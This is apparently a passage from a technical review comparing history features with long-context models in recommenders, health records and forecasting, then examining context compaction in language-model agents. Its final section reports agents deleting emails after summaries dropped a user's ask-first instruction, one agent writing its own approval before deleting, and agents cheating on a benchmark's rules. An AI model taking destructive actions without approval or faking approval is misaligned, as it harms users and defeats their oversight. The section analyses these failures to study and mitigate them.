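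Both tasks suit traces. In the random walk, averaging removes noise. In the T-maze, the signal appears only once, and nothing else changes the entries that record it. The experimenters also knew the corridor's length when they chose λ. For a purchase log with 50,000 products, a trace would need 50,000 entries to keep every product separate, and it would combine a customer's repeat purchases of the same product into one number.

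*Beyond Sliding Windows* (2025) introduces Adaptive Stacking, in which an agent with a small memory of exact observations learns which ones to keep or discard. On T-maze tasks, its agents did as well as agents that were given the ideal memory, while using far less memory than a window long enough to include the signal the agent must remember.

### Features that leak, go stale or don't match

History features can also fail by leaking, which means they contain information from after the prediction is made. Suppose a company wants to predict in March which customers will leave by June, and trains a model on last year's records. If the program counts each customer's complaints over the whole year, the count includes complaints made after March. The model will look accurate in testing and do worse in use, when those complaints haven't happened yet.

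A window's mean can leak later readings in a less obvious way. If a window contains the readings 10, 12, 11 and 15, its mean is 12. A model that has the first three readings and the mean can calculate the fourth, because 4 × 12 − 33 = 15. Lag-Llama attaches the window's mean to every token, so early tokens in a training window carry some information about later readings. A feature token at the start of a window causes the same problem if the program computes it from readings inside the window, since every later token can attend to it.

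Records that arrive late can also leak future information. A hospital may file a blood test under the time a nurse drew the blood, although the result arrived two days later. A feature based on that time would give the model results that no doctor had yet. To check for leaks, engineers can delete everything that arrived after a given moment, recompute the features and compare them with the values used in training, where any difference indicates a leak.

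A feature goes stale when new events happen before the program updates it. If a shop recomputes "days since last purchase" every night, a customer who bought a phone this morning may still have a value of 40 this afternoon, and the shop may keep advertising phones to them. The count of 1,000 flips goes stale even though the program keeps it up to date, because most of the flips in it no longer reflect how the coin behaves.

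Butera and colleagues recommend recomputing their saved summary vector from more recent readings if the series changes over time. They also trained the model to handle some delay by taking the older readings from random distances before the forecast, up to 336 steps, so that it couldn't rely on one particular distance. In testing, they used the full 336 steps.

The third common failure is computing the features differently in training and in use. Separate teams may write the code for the training data and the live system, and small differences are easy to miss. One version of a rolling mean may include the current hour while the other leaves it out, or one may fill missing readings with zeros and the other with the last known value.

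Memory traces can also differ between training and live use. If the program starts each training segment with a trace of zero and λ = 0.99, a constant reading of 50 produces a trace of only 32 after 100 steps. In a live system that has been updating the trace for a year, the same reading produces a trace of 50. The program can avoid this mismatch by computing the trace over the whole record before cutting it into segments, or by dividing the trace by 1 − λ^n, where *n* is the number of steps since the trace started.

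Lag features cause a similar problem when the forecast extends beyond the shortest lag. To predict demand 48 hours ahead, a feature for "the same hour the day before" needs a reading that won't exist for another 24 hours. Training records contain the real value, but a live system has to use its own forecast. Lag-Llama does this, and Achour and colleagues note that its errors can build up over long forecasts. A designer can use only lags longer than the forecast, such as 168 hours, but this leaves out the most recent day.

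Engineers can prevent most mismatches by saving the exact feature values that the live system supplies and training later versions of the model on them. A new feature has no saved values at first. Until enough accumulate, the team has to reconstruct the feature from old records, which is when leaks are most likely.

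## History features against longer sequences: what the comparisons show

A longer window can make some history features unnecessary, because the model can read the past events directly instead of a summary. Researchers have tried both longer windows and history features in recommendation, health records and forecasting. Most of their experiments change several things at once, so a gain seen with a longer history may partly come from a better network, and a loss seen after removing history features may have little to do with the window.

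### Recommendation: click rates and long logs

When someone opens a food-delivery app, the software selects a few hundred candidates, and a ranking model estimates how likely the user is to click on or buy each one. Ranking models usually receive cross features, which describe the user and one candidate together. For example, if the app has shown a user the same restaurant 40 times and the user has clicked on it 6 times, the user's past click rate for that restaurant is 0.15.

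Some newer recommenders treat a user's log like text and learn to predict the next item. They can process long histories efficiently, but training them this way requires removing the cross features. *MTGR* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much removing these features hurts performance at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company. Its model, also called MTGR, is a Transformer that keeps the cross features by including them in each candidate's token. The input has one token for each fact about the user, up to 1,000 for past items, up to 100 for items from the last few hours or day, and one for each candidate.

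Han and colleagues trained MTGR in three sizes on ten days of logs and also trained the smallest one without cross features. The table gives each model's AUC, averaged over users. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random item the user clicked on or bought above a random one they didn't. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the researchers treat a difference of 0.001 as significant.

| Model | Billion operations per example | AUC, clicks | AUC, purchases |
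|---|---|---|---|
| Best conventional ranking model | 0.86 | 0.6792 | 0.6550 |
| MTGR, small | 5.47 | 0.6826 | 0.6603 |
| MTGR, small, without cross features | not given | 0.6689 | 0.6514 |
| MTGR, large | 55.76 | 0.6865 | 0.6646 |

Removing the cross features from the small MTGR lowered its AUC by 0.0137 for clicks and 0.0089 for purchases. Increasing the model's computation tenfold raised AUC by only 0.0039 for clicks and 0.0043 for purchases. Without cross features, the small MTGR did about as well as the simplest conventional model in the comparison, which scored 0.6679 for clicks and 0.6504 for purchases.

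Han and colleagues conclude that scaling can't compensate for the missing cross features. Their evidence is indirect, because they report ablation results only for the small model. A large model without cross features might lose less, since it has more layers to compute the same quantities from the log.

The ablation also doesn't show how much of the loss comes from events outside the window. Many of the user's visits to a restaurant may be among the 1,100 history tokens, but a three-layer network would have to find them all and turn them into a rate. The history tokens list only items the user interacted with, so the 34 times the user ignored the restaurant are missing however long the window is. Without them, the model can't calculate a click rate. Other cross features at Meituan combine an item with a place and time, so they don't summarize the user's history.

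Engineers could separate these explanations by computing the cross features from only the events inside the window. If this restored most of the lost AUC, the model would be failing to calculate the features from events it already has. If it restored little, the loss would come from missing older or unlisted events.

Longer histories help even when the model has cross features. The small MTGR became steadily more accurate as Han and colleagues lengthened its input. In *LONGER*, Chai, Yang and colleagues (2025) give stronger evidence, using data from ByteDance, the company behind the video app Douyin. They had 5.2 billion examples of users seeing advertisements over 130 days, and they trained on the first 123 days and tested on the last seven. The inputs included cross features.

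DIN, an older network that weights past items by their similarity to the candidate, had an AUC of 0.8470 with the user's latest 50 interactions and 0.8498 with a long history. A Transformer that read 2,000 past items reached 0.8511, and LONGER reached 0.8529. Of the total gain of 0.0059 from the short-history DIN to LONGER, 0.0028 came from lengthening DIN's history and the rest came from better networks.

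LONGER reduces computation by merging every eight neighbouring items in the history into one token, which turns 2,000 items into 250 tokens. In the first layer, only the latest 100 of these and a few summary tokens serve as queries, but they can attend to all 250. This roughly halves the computation of the plain Transformer, from 3.73 to 1.91 billion operations. Spreading the 100 queries evenly over the history gave an AUC of 0.8518, and choosing the latest 100 tokens worked better.

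### Recommenders that use both

LONGER and similar systems usually summarize the history first and then combine the summary with the other features. Recent designs let the history and the other features interact from the start. *OneTrans* (Zhang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) puts past items and non-sequential features, such as price and past click rates, into one token sequence and processes it with a single Transformer. In tests on 29.1 billion examples, OneTrans improved the AUC for clicks by 1.13 percent over an old production model, while a separate history Transformer and feature network using about the same computation improved it by 0.57 percent. Lengthening the input helped OneTrans more than adding layers or widening the vectors.

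Huang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *HyFormer*, tested a related design on 3 billion examples from Douyin's search service. In each layer, tokens built from the features query the history, and the network then mixes the results with the features again. Huang and colleagues varied the number of past items and the number of attributes describing each, such as its author or how long the user watched it.

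| Past items | AUC with three attributes per item | AUC with seven attributes per item |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6489 | 0.6497 |
| 3,000 | 0.6499 | 0.6507 |

Describing each item in more detail gained 0.0008, almost as much as the 0.0010 from tripling the history length. The two gains were additive when HyFormer had both.

How much a longer history helps also depends on the network. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CCFormer*, trained a recommender at Tencent that repeatedly merges neighbouring items as it goes deeper. With 500 past items, it was about as accurate as HSTU, an earlier Transformer-like recommender, with 2,000. In a live test, users clicked 3.57 percent more often when CCFormer replaced a conventional model and the history became six times as long. But CCFormer also brought gains in two other services where the history length didn't change, including 1.71 percent more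 advertising revenue in one. The live tests therefore don't show how much the longer history contributed to the increase in clicks.

### Health records: where counts hold up

A hospital record is a list of coded events, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and laboratory tests. The simplest history features for such a record count how often each code appears. *Language Models Are An Effective Representation Learning Technique For Electronic Health Record* (Steinberg, Jung and colleagues, 2020) compared these counts with learned summaries on 3.4 million patient records from Stanford's hospitals.

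Some versions of the counts had separate totals for each code over the last 30 days, the period from 30 to 180 days ago, the rest of the past year and everything earlier. Some also counted broader categories, so that a code for one complication of type 1 diabetes also added to the totals for type 1 diabetes and for diabetes. The prediction then came from either logistic regression or gradient boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees.

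As one alternative, Steinberg and colleagues pretrained a recurrent encoder to predict the codes of a patient's next day from the earlier days. The encoder outputs 400 or 800 numbers, which a simple model uses to predict each outcome. The team also trained recurrent networks from scratch for each outcome. The table gives AUC on later patient records for models trained on the full training set.

| Outcome | Counts | Pretrained recurrent encoder | Recurrent network trained for the outcome |
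|---|---|---|---|
| Death during a hospital stay | 0.834 | 0.852 | 0.804 |
| Stay of seven days or more | 0.783 | 0.792 | 0.770 |
| Transfer to intensive care the next day | 0.792 | 0.837 | 0.831 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.809 | 0.814 | 0.808 |
| Abnormal blood sugar test (HbA1c) | 0.700 | 0.756 | 0.681 |

For three outcomes, counts predicted better than the networks trained from scratch, and for readmission the two tied. The networks received the order of events, which the counts discard, but did much better only for transfers to intensive care. That prediction is repeated every day of a stay, so the order of very recent events may matter more.

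The pretrained encoder did best on all five outcomes, though by only a small margin for readmission and long stays. Steinberg and colleagues repeated the tests with samples of 100 to 3,200 labelled patients. The encoder's advantage was greatest at the smallest sizes, where it improved AUC by 19 percent on average, compared with 3.5 percent on the full data.

Boosted trees trained on the counts beat logistic regression trained on the same counts by 4 to 21 percent, depending on the outcome. Comparing a neural network only with logistic regression on the counts can therefore make the network look better than it is. Steinberg and colleagues suggest that this explains some of the disagreement between earlier papers.

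### Health records: longer contexts

Most Transformers for health records have a window of 512 tokens. *Context Clues* (Wornow, Bedi and colleagues, 2024) used records that average 1,364 events per patient. Each event becomes one token, so the window covers less than 40 percent of the average record. Very sick patients can have tens of thousands of events.

Wornow and colleagues trained 16 models of about 120 million parameters on the records of 2.5 million patients. Two kinds were Transformers, GPT and Llama, named after the language models they copy, with windows of 512 to about 4,000 tokens. The others, Mamba and Hyena, don't use attention and had contexts of about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. The researchers then froze each model and trained a logistic regression on its output for each of 14 questions, such as whether a patient would go to intensive care or receive a new diagnosis of lupus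 within a year.

Mamba with 16,000 tokens had the highest average AUC, 0.807, compared with 0.777 for the best earlier model, a Transformer with a 512-token window. Mamba has both a new architecture and a context 32 times as long. Because it is recurrent and does not attend to a window of 16,000 tokens, its result supports longer histories, but not longer attention windows in particular.

Comparing the same architecture at different lengths gives better evidence. Mamba and Llama both became more accurate with more context, while Hyena became much worse beyond 4,000 tokens. GPT's results were mixed, and its predictions became erratic at some later positions. Replacing its absolute position numbers with an encoding of distances reduced this problem.

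Wornow and colleagues also divided the patients into quarters by how repetitive their records were. Hospitals often copy a chronic diagnosis from one visit to the next, so forty visits can fill forty tokens with the same code. A count stores all forty as one number. The table gives each model's Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (lower is better). Every model predicted worse for patients with more repetitive records.

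| Model and context | Least repetitive quarter | Most repetitive quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba, 1,000 tokens | 0.0644 | 0.0790 |
| Mamba, 16,000 tokens | 0.0605 | 0.0746 |
| Llama, 512 tokens | 0.0640 | 0.0792 |
| Llama, 4,000 tokens | 0.0627 | 0.0770 |

The longer context lowered Mamba's score by about 6 percent in both quarters, and a lower score is better. It improved results for patients with repetitive records, but no more than for other patients, so the difference between the two groups remained. The pattern was similar for patients with irregular gaps between events.

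Wornow and colleagues mainly compare their models with the earlier 512-token Transformer rather than with counts, and their questions differ from the five in Steinberg and colleagues' study. The two sets of AUC figures therefore can't show whether a long context beats well-made counts, or by how much. In Steinberg and colleagues' results, counts are strongest when there are many labelled patients and no large collection of records for pretraining.

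### Forecasting: patches instead of lags

Most general-purpose forecasting models now use longer windows instead of lag features. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (Chen and Wang, 2026) classifies six pretrained models by how they build tokens, and only Lag-Llama uses lagged values. TimesFM and Moirai turn each patch of consecutive readings into one token, which Chen and Wang describe as a common design because it is compact and fast.

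Patches greatly reduce the computation needed for long windows. With patches of 32 readings, a window that spans the 8,768 hours of the earlier Lag-Llama example takes 274 tokens and about 75,000 attention scores per head. One token per reading would take 77 million scores, and the lag tokens take 1,024. Patches need more computation than lags, but the model receives every reading between the lags, and nobody has to choose the lags.

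The newer models do well on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of 97 forecasting tasks. Each score is the model's error divided by that of the seasonal naive method, which uses a single lag, the value from one season earlier, as its forecast. Chronos-2 scores 0.485, TimesFM 2.5 scores 0.490 and Moirai 2.0 scores 0.516, while the best conventional method that Chen and Wang list scores 0.816. The pretrained models also learned from large and varied collections of series, so these scores don't show how much the longer window contributes.

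Tests that vary the window of a single model are more informative. *$t_0$* (2026), which introduces a forecaster trained with a window of 8,192 readings, limits the model to the most recent 64, 128 and so on up to the full window. With 1,024 readings, its error was within 5 percent of the full-window error, and with 4,096 it was within 1 percent. With 64 readings, the error rose by 42 percent on hourly series but by 3.7 percent on daily and slower ones. Sixty-four readings cover less than three daily cycles in an hourly series and nine weekly cycles in a daily one.

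Most of the series in the test were shorter than the largest windows, so lengthening the window added no data for them. These results therefore don't show that readings more than 1,024 steps back are useless. In one case, daily deaths from Covid-19, the model did 22 percent better with the last 64 readings than with all 182, which included the very different early months of the pandemic.

The useful length of history also depends on what a model is forecasting. *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (2026) compares next-day forecasts made from 6, 12 and 24 hours of history. For solar power, TimesFM's average error fell from 4.28 to 3.71 percent as the history grew from 6 to 24 hours. Wind forecasts improved somewhat less, and forecasts of electricity demand hardly improved beyond 12 hours. The test does not show whether a weekly lag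 would help, because no window reached back to the same hour a week earlier.

More history can also make a forecaster worse. *Retrieval Mechanisms Surpass Long-Context Scaling in Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports that errors rose as the window grew on ETTh1, a set of hourly measurements from an electrical transformer, and that a 3,000-hour window worsened performance by more than 68 percent. The paper attributes this to attention being poor at ignoring old noise, but the small dataset is another possible cause. ETTh1 has only about 17,000 readings, enough for fewer than six non-overlapping 3,000-hour windows, so a model trained on it alone can easily fit accidental patterns.

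The best result in that paper came from RAFT, which keeps a window of 720 hours, searches the older data for stretches that resemble it, and gives them to the forecaster as extra inputs. These stretches work like lag features whose lag varies with the recent data, so the designer doesn't have to choose a fixed one.

A model must have learned to use such inputs. Butera and colleagues noticed that when they left a gap between the older and the latest readings, forecasts from Moirai 2 and Timer-XL sometimes shifted up or down. They suggest that the gap caused the shift, because both models are meant to receive an uninterrupted series.

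With financial returns, a longer window helps even though the history contains little to predict from. *Conflicting History in Foundation Model Return Forecasts* (2026) compares inputs of 64 and 256 past returns in five models, and the longer input gave smaller errors in all five. But all the models did worse than always forecasting a return of zero, which had an average error of 154.8 hundredths of a percentage point. Their errors were larger by 0.3 to 2.0 hundredths with the long input and by 3.1 to 5.8 with the short one. The longer history probably just made the models less sensitive to recent shocks, which brought their forecasts closer to zero.

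Researchers have started to tune the window length. *Kairos* (2025) gives the pretrained models 2,048 readings where they can process that many. For the forecasting networks trained separately on each dataset, it uses either 2,048 readings or the length from the original publication, whichever gives the better result.

### What each approach costs

Using a long history can take much less computation than its length suggests, because many predictions can share the work. A ranking model scores hundreds of candidates for the same user, and the user's history is the same for each one. MTGR processes that history once per request and scores all the candidates together. Its large version needs 65 times as much computation per example as the conventional model it replaced, but costs 12 percent less to serve.

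OneTrans also keeps its attention cache between requests, so it processes only the items added since the user's last visit. Its largest version needs about 140 times as much computation per training batch as an old production model, but with these and other optimizations, the slowest 1 percent of its responses take at least 13.2 milliseconds, compared with 13.6 for the old model. In LONGER, reusing the history across candidates reduced the loss of serving capacity from 40 percent to 6.8 percent.

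Cross features differ for every candidate, so the software can't share them in this way. With 300 candidates and 50 cross features, it has to look up or compute 15,000 values for each request. Each value takes little compute, and a single user-level feature, such as the number of orders in the last 90 days, takes almost none. When a hospital makes one prediction for one patient, it has no other candidates to share the history with, and boosted trees on a table of counts need far less compute than a pretrained network.

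Longer windows remove some of the engineering work on history features but add work on training software. At Meituan, people designed the cross features by hand over years, and each feature can leak, go stale or differ between training and use. To train MTGR, Han and colleagues had to rebuild their training software, including the tables that store a vector for each user and item and the method for balancing long and short histories across processors.

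Histories can also leak information about later events into earlier predictions. MTGR groups all the candidates a user saw in one period into a single training example, so an evening order could reveal information about the user's choices that afternoon. Han and colleagues prevented this with a mask that compares event times. Removing the mask lowered the small model's AUC for purchases from 0.6603 to 0.6587.

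OneTrans offers some evidence that the network can take over the manual work of grouping features into tokens. Grouping related features by hand gave an AUC for clicks 0.10 percent lower than letting the network divide them up. The network still received features that people had designed, however.

The amount of data needed depends on whether a suitable pretrained model exists. Steinberg and colleagues' encoder needed few labelled patients for each new outcome only because it had already learned from millions of records. A small hospital may not have that many, and they didn't test whether an encoder trained at one hospital works at another. Counts need no pretraining. Developers of pretrained forecasters supply most of the training data, so users can apply the models to a new series without further training. But a new series can still be too short for a long window or a long lag.

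Having to choose history features in advance matters less when the features are broad. Steinberg and colleagues' counts cover more than 20,000 codes, so they can help with many questions that nobody anticipated when choosing them. But if a rash and a new prescription both occurred two years ago, the counts can't show which came first, while a window that includes both events can. That order might indicate whether the drug caused the rash.

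Meituan's click rates are much more specialized. A user's click rate on each restaurant would be of limited help if the company later wanted to predict whether that user would order for a group. Engineers would have to create a new feature from old logs, which they could do only if the company had kept them.

The 14 questions in *Context Clues* partly test this flexibility, because Wornow and colleagues trained the models only to predict the next event and then used the frozen models for every question. Each question still needed its own labelled examples to train the logistic regression. All 14 concerned risks that hospitals commonly predict, so the results provide little evidence about an unusual request that depends on one event from years ago.

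## Text summaries in language-model agents

History features depend on someone listing in advance what will matter, which is hard to do for a language-model agent. An agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, such as a program that reads files or deletes emails, receives the output and picks its next action. Each output takes up room in the context window. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that a single run on either of two benchmarks, rebuilding a program from scratch or improving a small language model, produces several hundred thousand tokens on average.

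When the window is nearly full, the software around the model usually requests a text summary of the work so far, removes the older context and has the model continue from the summary, a process called compaction.

### One compaction, step by step

Compaction usually starts when the token count reaches a threshold. Anthropic's *Compaction* guide gives a default of 150,000 tokens and a minimum of 50,000. The *Compaction* page for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software gives a default of 90 percent of the window. OpenAI lets developers choose the threshold, and its sample code uses 200,000 tokens. On GPT-6 Astra, that threshold would normally avoid the higher price for long prompts.

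The software then adds an instruction after the history, and the model writes the summary. Anthropic's default instruction is to write down "the state, next steps, learnings etc." so that the model can continue the task. It doesn't mention rules that the user has set. Developers can write their own instruction, which replaces the default entirely.

Agents can keep or reload some text without summarizing it. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a version that summarizes only the older turns and keeps the latest ones word for word. According to Anthropic, its coding agent, Claude Code, reloads the project's main instruction file and rereads up to five recently changed files. For a file longer than 5,000 tokens, it restores only the location. Rules that apply only to certain files go into the summary, and their exact wording returns only when the agent next opens one of those files.

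The model's new context is therefore

system prompt + summary + recent turns or files

and the model takes its next step from there. OpenAI's version returns an encrypted item instead of readable text, so a user can't check what it left out.

When the window fills again, the model summarizes its current context, including the previous summary, as *RECAP* (2026) describes. The summary thus resembles a recurrent state that the model writes in words and updates once per segment. The summary's length barely depends on the length of the history. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), open models summarized histories of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, and the average summary length stayed between about 300 and 860 tokens. At 100,000 tokens, the history was on average 182 times as long as the summary.

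Compaction can save a lot of computation. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens and a task takes 500 steps. Without compaction, the last request contains a million tokens, and all 500 requests together contain about 250 million. If the agent summarizes its context every 150,000 tokens, the total is about 39 million. The cost falls by less, because providers generally charge less for cached input.

A simpler method deletes old material by rule. Anthropic's *Context editing* page describes clearing old tool results, which suits agents that call many tools and no longer need the early outputs. In Salle and colleagues' version, the tool's name and the request stay in the context, and a short placeholder replaces the output. Clearing tool results needs no extra model call and leaves the user's messages alone, but it can't shrink a conversation that consists mostly of messages.

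### Notes and stored transcripts

Many agents can also write notes to files. The British institute's software can warn the model to save notes before a compaction. According to Anthropic, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 KB of its saved notes into the context, whichever is shorter.

The other common supplement is a full transcript. Salle and colleagues built a version that writes every message and tool output to a file before each compaction and gives the file's location in the summary, so the agent can search the file later.

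A summary replaces its source, and each later compaction rewrites the summary. Notes and transcripts saved in files keep their exact wording until someone edits them, and the agent can reread them at any time. The agent has to choose what to write in its notes before it knows what it will need, much as a recurrent layer's state is updated before later tokens are processed, but it can choose what to retrieve from a transcript afterwards, as with full attention.

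An agent searches a transcript only if something in its current context gives it a reason to. If the summary mentions a design decision without the details, the agent can look them up, but if the summary omits an instruction to ask before deleting anything, the agent has no reason to look for one.

After a conversation is compacted into a summary, an agent can recover missing details from the full transcript only if it still has access to it. *The locked chat* (EshAlora, 2026) is one user's account of writing a story with Claude over more than 6,000 messages. After early compactions, a system note said that a file contained the full conversation. After a later one, the older transcript was gone, and the model reported that looking up the text in the chat itself returned only redacted content. The app had not mentioned that the chat had a safety flag or that the original text was out of reach.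 The model filled in one missing event with a wrong guess.

### How an instruction disappears

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting emails anyway. Yue said the instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which "lost my original instruction" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Yue couldn't stop the agent from a phone and had to run to the computer (Ahmed, "The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'", *Fortune*, 2026).

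Wang and colleagues recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and an inbox of 460 emails totaling about 157,000 tokens. They set the compaction threshold at 100,000 tokens so that the agent would have to compact before it finished reading. The task was to go through the whole inbox and suggest which newsletters, promotions and outdated messages to delete, but not to act until told.

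In one session, the agent first listed emails and suggested deletions, as the user had asked. It deleted nothing while that instruction was still in its window. At 100,000 tokens, the model wrote a summary that described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails and left out the instruction to suggest deletions first. The software then sent a neutral message to continue, and the agent deleted 10 emails. This was the obvious next step given the summary, and nothing left in the context contradicted it.

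Wang and colleagues made 20 such summaries and continued from each one five times, using a different neutral phrase each time, such as "Keep going." No session contained a deletion before compaction. Afterwards, the agent deleted emails in 30 of the 100 continuations. It did so in 28 of the 75 continuations whose summary omitted the instruction (about 37 percent) and in 2 of the 25 whose summary kept it (8 percent).

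The experiment had no group that continued without compaction, so it doesn't show how many deletions would have happened anyway later in a long session. A cleaner comparison repeated the instruction in the first message after the same summaries, which reduced the number of continuations with deletions from 30 to 13. In one of the 13, the agent wrote something like an approval itself and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool in the same step. The tool had no approval check of its own. A check in the software would have blocked every deletion, whatever the summary contained.

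### How often summaries drop rules

Wang and colleagues then tested 15 rules of this kind, from waiting for approval before sending a message to giving measurements in metric units. They added each rule to the first user message of 50 long conversations or agent logs in each of three settings. The methods they tested preserved an average of 17 percent of the rules. Keeping only the five latest turns preserved almost none. GPT-5.4-mini, the only proprietary model in the test, kept between 6.7 and 98 percent, depending on the setting.

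The rule's position had a large effect. The table shows the percentage of rules that survived in agent logs when gpt-oss-120b wrote the summaries.

| Position of the rule | Log of 50,000 tokens | Log of 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First user message | 59 | 36 |
| Middle | 70 | 57 |
| Last user message | 81 | 80 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the better survival of late rules to their being closer to the request for a summary, which comes at the end. People often give rules at the start, where they are least likely to survive. With this model, labelling a rule as important raised its survival rate in 100,000-token logs from 24 to 38 percent.

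Losing a rule from the summary does not always change what the model does. Of 126 rules that people had written in real software bug reports, no method kept more than 28.6 percent in the summary. Models still chose the action that followed the rule 80 to 86 percent of the time after compaction, compared with 93 to 98 percent when the researchers restated the rule. Many of these rules probably match what a model would do by default. Models followed the 15 test rules only about 54 percent of the time after compaction, close to chance on a question with two answers.

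Newer models in real use lose fewer rules. Salle and colleagues studied 44 recorded coding sessions between people and Claude Code and found that 81 percent of the users' requirements survived the next compaction. With a second language model as the judge, the figure was 75.5 percent. The sessions used better models than most of Wang and colleagues' tests, and the users' requirements were part of the work in progress, while the 15 rules in those tests had little to do with the conversations around them. Summaries dropped 6 percent of the requirements about what to build, but 36 percent of those about how to work and 37 percent of those about what to leave alone.

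Repeated compaction causes summaries to omit more of an agent's instructions. In one of Salle and colleagues' benchmarks, the agent had to recreate a program under three rules: no copying the original, no internet access and no wrapping the original in new code. The summary prompt asked for constraints that should persist, but the average summary still omitted 0.92 of the three rules at the first compaction, 1.93 by the tenth and 2.65 by the thirtieth. A rule missing from one summary can't return in the next, because nothing in the context restates it. Models differed widely, with Claude Opus 4.6 omitting 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitting 2.73.

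Some agents cheated on this benchmark, but they began before their first compaction, so the rules missing from their summaries can't explain why they started. An agent that is already breaking a rule may also be less likely to include it in its summary.

The most effective remedy in these studies stores rules separately from the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message and add any lasting rule to a list, which the software attaches after every summary. This list contained 90 to 95 percent of the test rules, and models followed them 93 to 96 percent of the time. On ordinary chat logs, summaries made with a prompt specifically requesting rules kept at most 38 percent of them. Because the small model reads only the user's messages, it took at most about 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens of history.

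### Task success with and without summaries

An agent can lose its rules and still score well. Salle and colleagues ran GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 on benchmarks that last for hours, including one in which agents reimplement published machine-learning papers. They started compaction at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The two GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average at the lowest threshold and at most twice at the highest. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, whose windows hold about a million tokens, scored about the same at every threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex, whose window holds 400,000 tokens, scored 0.38 on the paper-reimplementation benchmark at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens and above.

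At the 160,000-token threshold, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about the same on the papers with every method. The table gives the other two models' scores.

| Method | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Model summarizes its own history | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Same, with old tool outputs cleared | little change | little change |
| Same, with the full transcript in a file | little change | 0.24 |
| Same, without the model's earlier reasoning | 0.43 | little change |
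| Claude Haiku 4.5 writes the summary | 0.43 | 0.18 |

Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction* advises developers to let a smaller model write the summaries. In this test, that was safe only for Claude Opus 4.6, which comes from the same company as Haiku. The full transcript never helped, although in principle it loses nothing. These scores come from three papers with two runs per setting, so only the large differences mean much.

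Salle and colleagues attribute the small effect on the million-token models partly to the benchmarks, in which the goal never changes, no user adds instructions, and the agent's progress is in files that it can reread. Summaries do much worse when an answer depends on nearly every line of the input. In an experiment that Salle and colleagues cite, an agent built on GPT-5 with compaction scored 70.5 on a web-research test but 0.1 on a test of that kind.

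Shortening the context can also improve results, because models use long windows imperfectly. Anthropic gives this as a reason for compaction. Salle and colleagues report that Anthropic measured a 29 percent improvement on an internal search test just from clearing old tool results by a fixed rule, without summaries. The threshold tests found no benefit from earlier compaction, but they never let the context grow beyond 38 percent of the larger windows, and clutter might matter more in fuller windows. Compacting earlier also has mixed effects on whether rules survive. Each summary covers a shorter history, which helps preserve a rule, but a session contains more summaries, and each one may drop it.

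### Training a model to write better summaries

A model that has never worked from its own summaries may not do it well. *ReSum* (2025) trains search agents on runs that include such summaries. A run with two summaries becomes three segments, each starting from the question and the latest summary, if there is one. Training compares the final result with other attempts at the same question and gives all three segments the same credit, so an early search earns credit if it contributed to a correct answer much later.

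*CompactionRL* (2026) includes summary writing among the actions that training can improve. When little room remains in the context window, the model writes a summary and continues from that and a short stretch of recent history. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has also included summaries in the training of its Composer model.

The final result is a weak signal of a summary's quality because many later actions, and perhaps further compactions, also affect it. A summary can be blamed for a later bad decision or credited for a lucky recovery. *RECAP* therefore adds a second signal that scores the effect of each compaction directly. Çakar and Pehlevan's recovery method addresses a similar problem for dropped chunks.

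Training also takes a lot of computation. Each summary changes the context that the model works from, so training has to use separate segments instead of one continuous run. *FoldAct* (2025) reduces the computation by training on a sample of the turns. It also notes that summaries contribute only a small part of the training signal, although they matter a great deal in long tasks.

Training an agent to write summaries doesn't protect a user's rules unless the reward measures whether the agent follows them. An inbox agent rewarded for deleting promotional mail would succeed with a summary that omits the user's instruction to "ask before deleting", and training would then reinforce that summary.
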